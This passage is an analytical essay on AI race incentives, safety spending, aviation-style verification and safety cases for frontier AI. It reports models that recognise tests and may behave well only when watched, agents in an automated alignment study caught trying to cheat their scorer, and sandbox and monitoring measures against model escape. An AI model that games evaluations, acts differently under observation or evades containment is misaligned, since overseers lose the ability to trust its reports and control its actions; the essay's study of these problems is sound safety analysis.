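In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With m at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

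The danger in this model comes mainly from the assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything and that safety always reduces speed. It doesn't come from teams escaping the harm, since every team suffers fully from a disaster. So far, the market for AI models doesn't fit the first assumption well. In Zvi's view, Anthropic had a poor third quarter against OpenAI, yet its revenue grew by 45% over the previous quarter. The assumption fits better if a developer expects one later system to be decisive. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to have its models improve their successors and believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

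### Newer tests of the race account

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A developer that arrives early has a better chance at a commercial prize but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, when the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A limit on research that applied to all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

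Gan also models a requirement that every developer put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. This suggests that a higher safety share is a poor substitute for more time, but the result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. In the model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the share therefore speeds up learning by only about 62%. If safety research responded better to compute, raising the safety share would compare better with allowing more time.

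The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He also set the strength of competition so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The model can therefore show how strong competition must be to explain a race at that speed, but not whether developers are racing. On Gan's average, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The rest comes from the danger each developer imposes on the others, which is closer to the problem liability law tries to solve.

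Slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives developers less time at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when they reach the next one. In Gan's model, a slower pace without any safety learning could add risk, because it would prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

An experiment gives some evidence on how people behave in a race, though the players weren't AI developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when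 the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference in how safely people played at 60% and 90%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either.

They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. In the fullest analyses, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move rose by about 80 to 90% if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After two safe moves, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead linked being further ahead to more unsafe choices. The finding that players copy a rival's risks is therefore better supported, but it still needs a new experiment designed to test it.

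### When developers can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat the race between AI developers as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely. An invented example with two developers illustrates these factors. Each number is the first developer's payoff.

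| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 8 | 1 |
| Developer rushes | 10 | 4 |

Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both tested. The first factor that makes cooperation easier is trust, the developer's confidence that its rival will test. Cooperation is also easier if developers gain more by testing together (the 8), if a developer loses less by testing alone (the 1), if it gains less by rushing alone (the 10), and if rushing together hurts both more (the 4).

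With these payoffs, even a developer that fully trusts its rival to test does better by rushing, because 10 is more than 8. If customers or regulators punish the lone rusher, so that the 10 becomes a 7, testing is the better choice for a developer that is more than 75% sure its rival will test. If help for the lone tester also raises the 1 to a 3, being more than 50% sure is enough. A law that required approval before sale would do more than either change, because a developer that rushed could not sell its product.

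Askell, Brundage and Hadfield said only that competition could create this problem, and they called for work on whether it would. One of the five factors seems to be present. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but not the same reason to be careful itself, because its own precautions can't protect it from a rival's accident.

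### What Anthropic has told investors and the public

Anthropic describes much of this pressure in its own documents. New models bring in usage and revenue, and the company told investors in a filing that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express. Safety research competes with that work for the same limited resources. Anthropic also warned in the filing, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals that don't bind themselves in the same way.

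Anthropic also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These passages show that Anthropic considers the conflict between speed and safety real enough to tell investors about, but prospectuses list risks so exhaustively that the warnings aren't evidence of how often Anthropic sacrifices safety work.

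Anthropic's public shareholders will have little power to demand faster releases, because its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company acknowledges that the founders may make decisions that reduce the value of the shares. They could therefore delay a model despite shareholder pressure, but they may still choose not to if they think a delay would give the lead to a less careful company.

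Anthropic cited competition when it changed its safety policy. Under earlier versions, it promised to stop training a model that reached a specified threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect since 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the race model, in which only a team with a clear lead can be safe without being overtaken.

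Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. The employee who led the rewrite also thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. Still, a promise that ends when competitors don't match it gives the public little protection during a race, when they would need it most.

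### Proposals to slow down together

If no company will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic said in a report that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Staff at AI companies asked for joint pacing in a July letter. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

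Business Today contrasts the essay with Anthropic's launch of Opus 5.5 ten days later. Amodei may still have been sincere, because a company that would rather everyone slowed down still loses customers if it does so alone. In Gan's model, when one developer holds back, its rivals slow down only partially. But Anthropic's promise is conditional, so the company gets credit for offering to slow down and gives up nothing unless its rivals accept.

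A joint limit would need some way to check compliance, such as the compute audits that Dean and Larsen propose. Gan describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing about rivals' progress raises the danger, but the teams they study can't make an agreement. Knowing a rival's progress may help a developer keep to an agreement, but may tempt it to cut corners if there isn't one.

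The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit how fast developers move. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. A private agreement to limit speed might be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. The companies would therefore probably want the government's approval first.

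### Delays and safety that sells

Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example is a fair objection to the simple view that competition would stop any developer from holding back a model on its own. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

Several AI developers delayed or shelved models in 2026. The Indian Express reports from the public filing that Anthropic delayed the first training of an advanced model by more than a month. The delay was meant to protect Anthropic's technology from theft, so it was partly an investment in the company's own property. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way. The news came six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, when a company afraid of falling behind would have had the most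 reason to release its next model.

Overlapping releases may have made that decision easier. Frequent releases make every delay expensive, but they also make each model less important. If another model will be ready within months, a developer that withdraws one loses some months of extra sales but keeps its place in the market.

Safety work can also increase sales. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes ignores instructions, so a developer that fixes the problem has a better product. The race model can include this effect if a team wins back a fraction b of the score that safety costs it, because customers prefer the safer product. The safety level then becomes m / (h · n · (1 − b)). For five teams with m and h both at 1, and nobody aware of any team's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% if b is one half. If b is 0.8 or more, every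 team chooses complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The value of b depends on who would suffer the harm. Customers will pay to avoid an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Strict enforcement against misuse also drives some paying customers away. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. Not all of those customers were dangerous, but Anthropic would have earned less if it had caught them sooner.

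## Whether more money could buy verification of AI models

Weak approval rules, a small chance of paying for harm and a high cost of delay all explain low safety spending, but these explanations assume that more spending would achieve something. A developer could answer that more spending would hardly lower the chance of a serious failure, p(s), or add to the evidence of safety, e(s).

This can explain low spending only if safety work is very ineffective. In the example of a failure that would do $100 billion of harm, k is roughly what a firm must spend to cut the chance of failure by 63%. The earlier tables fixed k at $50 million. This table varies k for a firm that is certain to pay for all the harm and loses nothing through delay.

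| k | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $150 million | 0.05% |
| $200 million | $322 million | 0.2% |
| $368 million | $368 million | 0.37% |
| $600 million | $306 million | 0.6% |
| $900 million | $95 million | 0.9% |
| $1 billion or more | Nothing | 1% |

As safety work gets less effective, the firm should at first spend more on it, because each reduction in risk costs more but is still worth having. The best amount to spend starts to fall only when k passes about $370 million. The difficulty of making AI safe is therefore a reason for a developer to spend less only if safety work is nearly useless.

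If no known method can raise the evidence e(s) to the threshold E, a firm can't buy approval at any price.

### What DO-178C takes for granted

Engineers decide whether flight software has passed a test by checking the result against its requirements. Nobody can write such requirements for everything a general-purpose model might do, since customers use it for tasks its developer never thought of. Even a narrow rule such as "don't help with cyberattacks" is hard to turn into requirements. A request for a program that finds weak passwords on a hospital's network could come from the hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the network, and the right response depends on who is asking.

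The other two foundations of DO-178C, traceability and coverage, also fail for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. People can't interpret a network's weights, so they can't trace them to requirements as they can lines of code. Every input also exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage.

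Researchers have tried to devise a better measure of coverage. One proposal, neuron coverage, counts a neuron as covered only if a test activates it strongly. But in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage tended to produce less natural tests that found fewer defects.

A developer can still test a model statistically. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Three million clean tests would therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a million, and at an assumed one cent each, they would cost $30,000. This gives developers an advantage over aircraft makers, who can't fly a plane a billion times before selling it. But even with a failure rate that low, a service that handles a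 billion requests a day could fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This wasn't true of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model might do something similar without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

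Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 99% of the three million tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30,000 tests then provide any evidence about ordinary use, and they support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. Running a hundred times as many tests would restore the original claim for $3 million, which a large developer could easily afford. But if the model recognises every test, running more won't help. The developer also doesn't know what percentage the model recognises, so it can't tell how much its results show about ordinary use. Spending on more realistic tests, or on ways to detect when a model recognises a test, would probably help more than spending on more tests of the same kind.

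### How aviation treats machine learning

Aviation is a useful test of the claim that methods for verifying AI models don't exist yet, because aviation firms already spend heavily on verification and have a strong incentive to find a way to certify machine learning. So far, aviation authorities have accepted machine learning mainly by restricting what it may do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing guidance since 2020. The guidance centers on learning assurance, which extends the usual checks to the data and the training process. Developers must show that their data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, test the model on separate data, and quantify how well its performance will carry over to new inputs. They must also show that the model works the same way after they move it from the computers used to train it to the one on the aircraft.

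According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA said it would initially accept machine learning only outside software levels A and B, and only if engineers trained the model offline on labelled examples. A firm couldn't get around this by calling the model a small part of a larger system.

EASA's rules are still unfinished. The agency published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that it had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. Frontier AI developers already depend on reinforcement learning as a routine part of training, but EASA is only beginning to write guidance for it.

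The detailed standard is late too. In 2019, RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, and the engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee, known as WG-114 and G-34, to write ED-324, also called ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee hadn't agreed on guidance for A or B.

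The American approach starts from individual products. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. They chose it for its low risk, as it is level D software and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the engineers right answers to compare it with, while a developer of a general-purpose model has no such algorithm.

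Small networks can sometimes meet the much higher standard of mathematical proof. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that 300-neuron networks for avoiding mid-air collisions had certain safety properties. Frontier models are many millions of times larger, and a proof also requires a precise statement of what to prove.

This strongly supports part of the rival explanation. If aviation specialists can't yet agree on what evidence would be enough for a small machine-learning component at level A, an AI developer couldn't produce that evidence for a general-purpose model by hiring more testers. But aviation hasn't lowered its threshold in response. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Firms that can't produce the evidence must use the technology for something less dangerous or leave it out.

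### Where spending already helps

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some of the best evidence that resources can reduce known problems. The study, done largely at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct a model's bad behaviour. It covered ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

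For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. A monitor then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They couldn't use the benchmarks' data for training or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

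The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. If a method raises the share of cases in which a model behaves well from 40% to 85%, it closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was at least one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

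The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the audits by Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

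The comparison strongly favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try again after each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than this group. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%.

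The cost is perhaps the more important result. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for training. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, so 65% may overstate how well the corrected model would behave elsewhere.

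So for failures that people can already measure, k may be quite small. Measuring failures is the harder part. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so someone has to build several good tests for each failure. Rare or new failures have no benchmark at all, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their gains last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally get.

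Paying agents to do less measurable research could make matters worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Agents may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could then become confident in a model that isn't safe. In the cost model, e(s) would seem to rise while p(s) stayed the same. This could happen even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. In Chen's study, monitors did detect agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

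Containing a model requires much less new science than verifying one. A sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs an untrusted model, is ordinary software, and engineers can test a requirement like "no live internet access". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI cut training clusters off from the internet, put the models in virtual machines, and now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Virtual machines and isolated networks are decades old, so OpenAI could have bought much of this protection before July, and the lack of a science of AI verification can't explain why it waited.

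### A minimum share for safety

Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors made the best-known proposal for a spending floor in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, had made a similar recommendation at a meeting in England in October 2023.

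A spending floor would address a weakness in the market. Safety research often helps competitors as much as the firm that pays for it, so each firm has a reason to leave it to others. Better research could also raise the ceiling on e(s), which no single product's testing budget will do. If every developer had to meet the same floor, none would fall behind its rivals by paying for this research.

The difficulty is in deciding what counts. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute: 6 for safety, 14 for projects that serve safety and capability equally, 40 for final training runs, and 40 for other capability research. Its safety share could rise to a third without any change in the work:

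| How the developer counts | Safety | R&D total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed projects count as capability work | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Mixed projects count as safety work | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Final training runs also count as production instead of R&D | 20 | 60 | 33% |

The phrase "safety and ethical use" allows even more relabelling, since it could include much ordinary product work. The meaning of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute shifted considerably, even though the company chose the words itself. Auditors could enforce a common definition, but they would have to judge the purpose of thousands of projects, and the companies would know far more about those projects.

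An honest minimum for safety spending would also provide more money than some kinds of safety work could use. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, including $0.3 billion on safety. Raising the safety share to a third would add about $1.4 billion over those six months. If each automated search in Chen's study cost $960 for the agents and $720 for chips (240 hours at an assumed $3 an hour), the extra money would pay for about 800,000 searches, but nobody has that many well-measured failures to work on. Anthropic could spend the money on larger experiments instead, but finding good questions and people to supervise the answers would take longer than renting chips.

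Finally, a minimum set as a percentage of spending discourages efficiency. A developer that halved the cost of its evaluations would fall below the minimum and have to buy something else to meet it.

DO-178C avoids these problems because it doesn't set a budget share. It lists objectives, and the maker pays whatever it costs to meet them. The share of about half in avionics results from those objectives and from testing that firms would do anyway. If better tools lower the share, the authority has no reason to object. An evidence rule for AI might likewise leave the safety share well below half if developers could automate most of the tests. Copying only the percentage from avionics would therefore leave out the objectives, which create the incentive.

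### Evidence before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses it as a way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike DO-178C, a safety case doesn't need a fixed list of objectives, which suits a field whose methods change every few months. The developer proposes the argument, and a reviewer looks for gaps in it.

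On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and accepted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Such a rule could address dangers that arise before release, like the attack on Hugging Face, which approval before sale could not.

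The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more detail in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, as a backup for the kind of automatic shutdown that failed in September.

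By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slowed its releases. If so, the company is already accepting some delay to raise e(s), though no law requires it to.

A safety case can also use evidence that money can already buy. A developer may be unable to show that a model in training is well behaved, but it might show that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors will catch most attempts to escape. OpenAI takes roughly this approach, relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment then. This resembles aviation's practice of limiting what a machine-learning component can do. The argument gets much weaker once the developer releases the model to customers who want it to use the internet and act on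 their behalf.

The main weakness of OpenAI's scheme is that the company sets its own threshold. Every reviewer named in the September proposal works for OpenAI, so they would face the same kind of pressure as Boeing's certification staff. A veto helps only if someone is willing to use it against a project that the company's revenue may depend on. OpenAI's earlier decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its managers are sometimes willing to do so.

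Outside review would help, but only if the reviewers check the work carefully. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. He blamed the manufacturer, the defence ministry's project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, which had supported the safety case without checking it properly.
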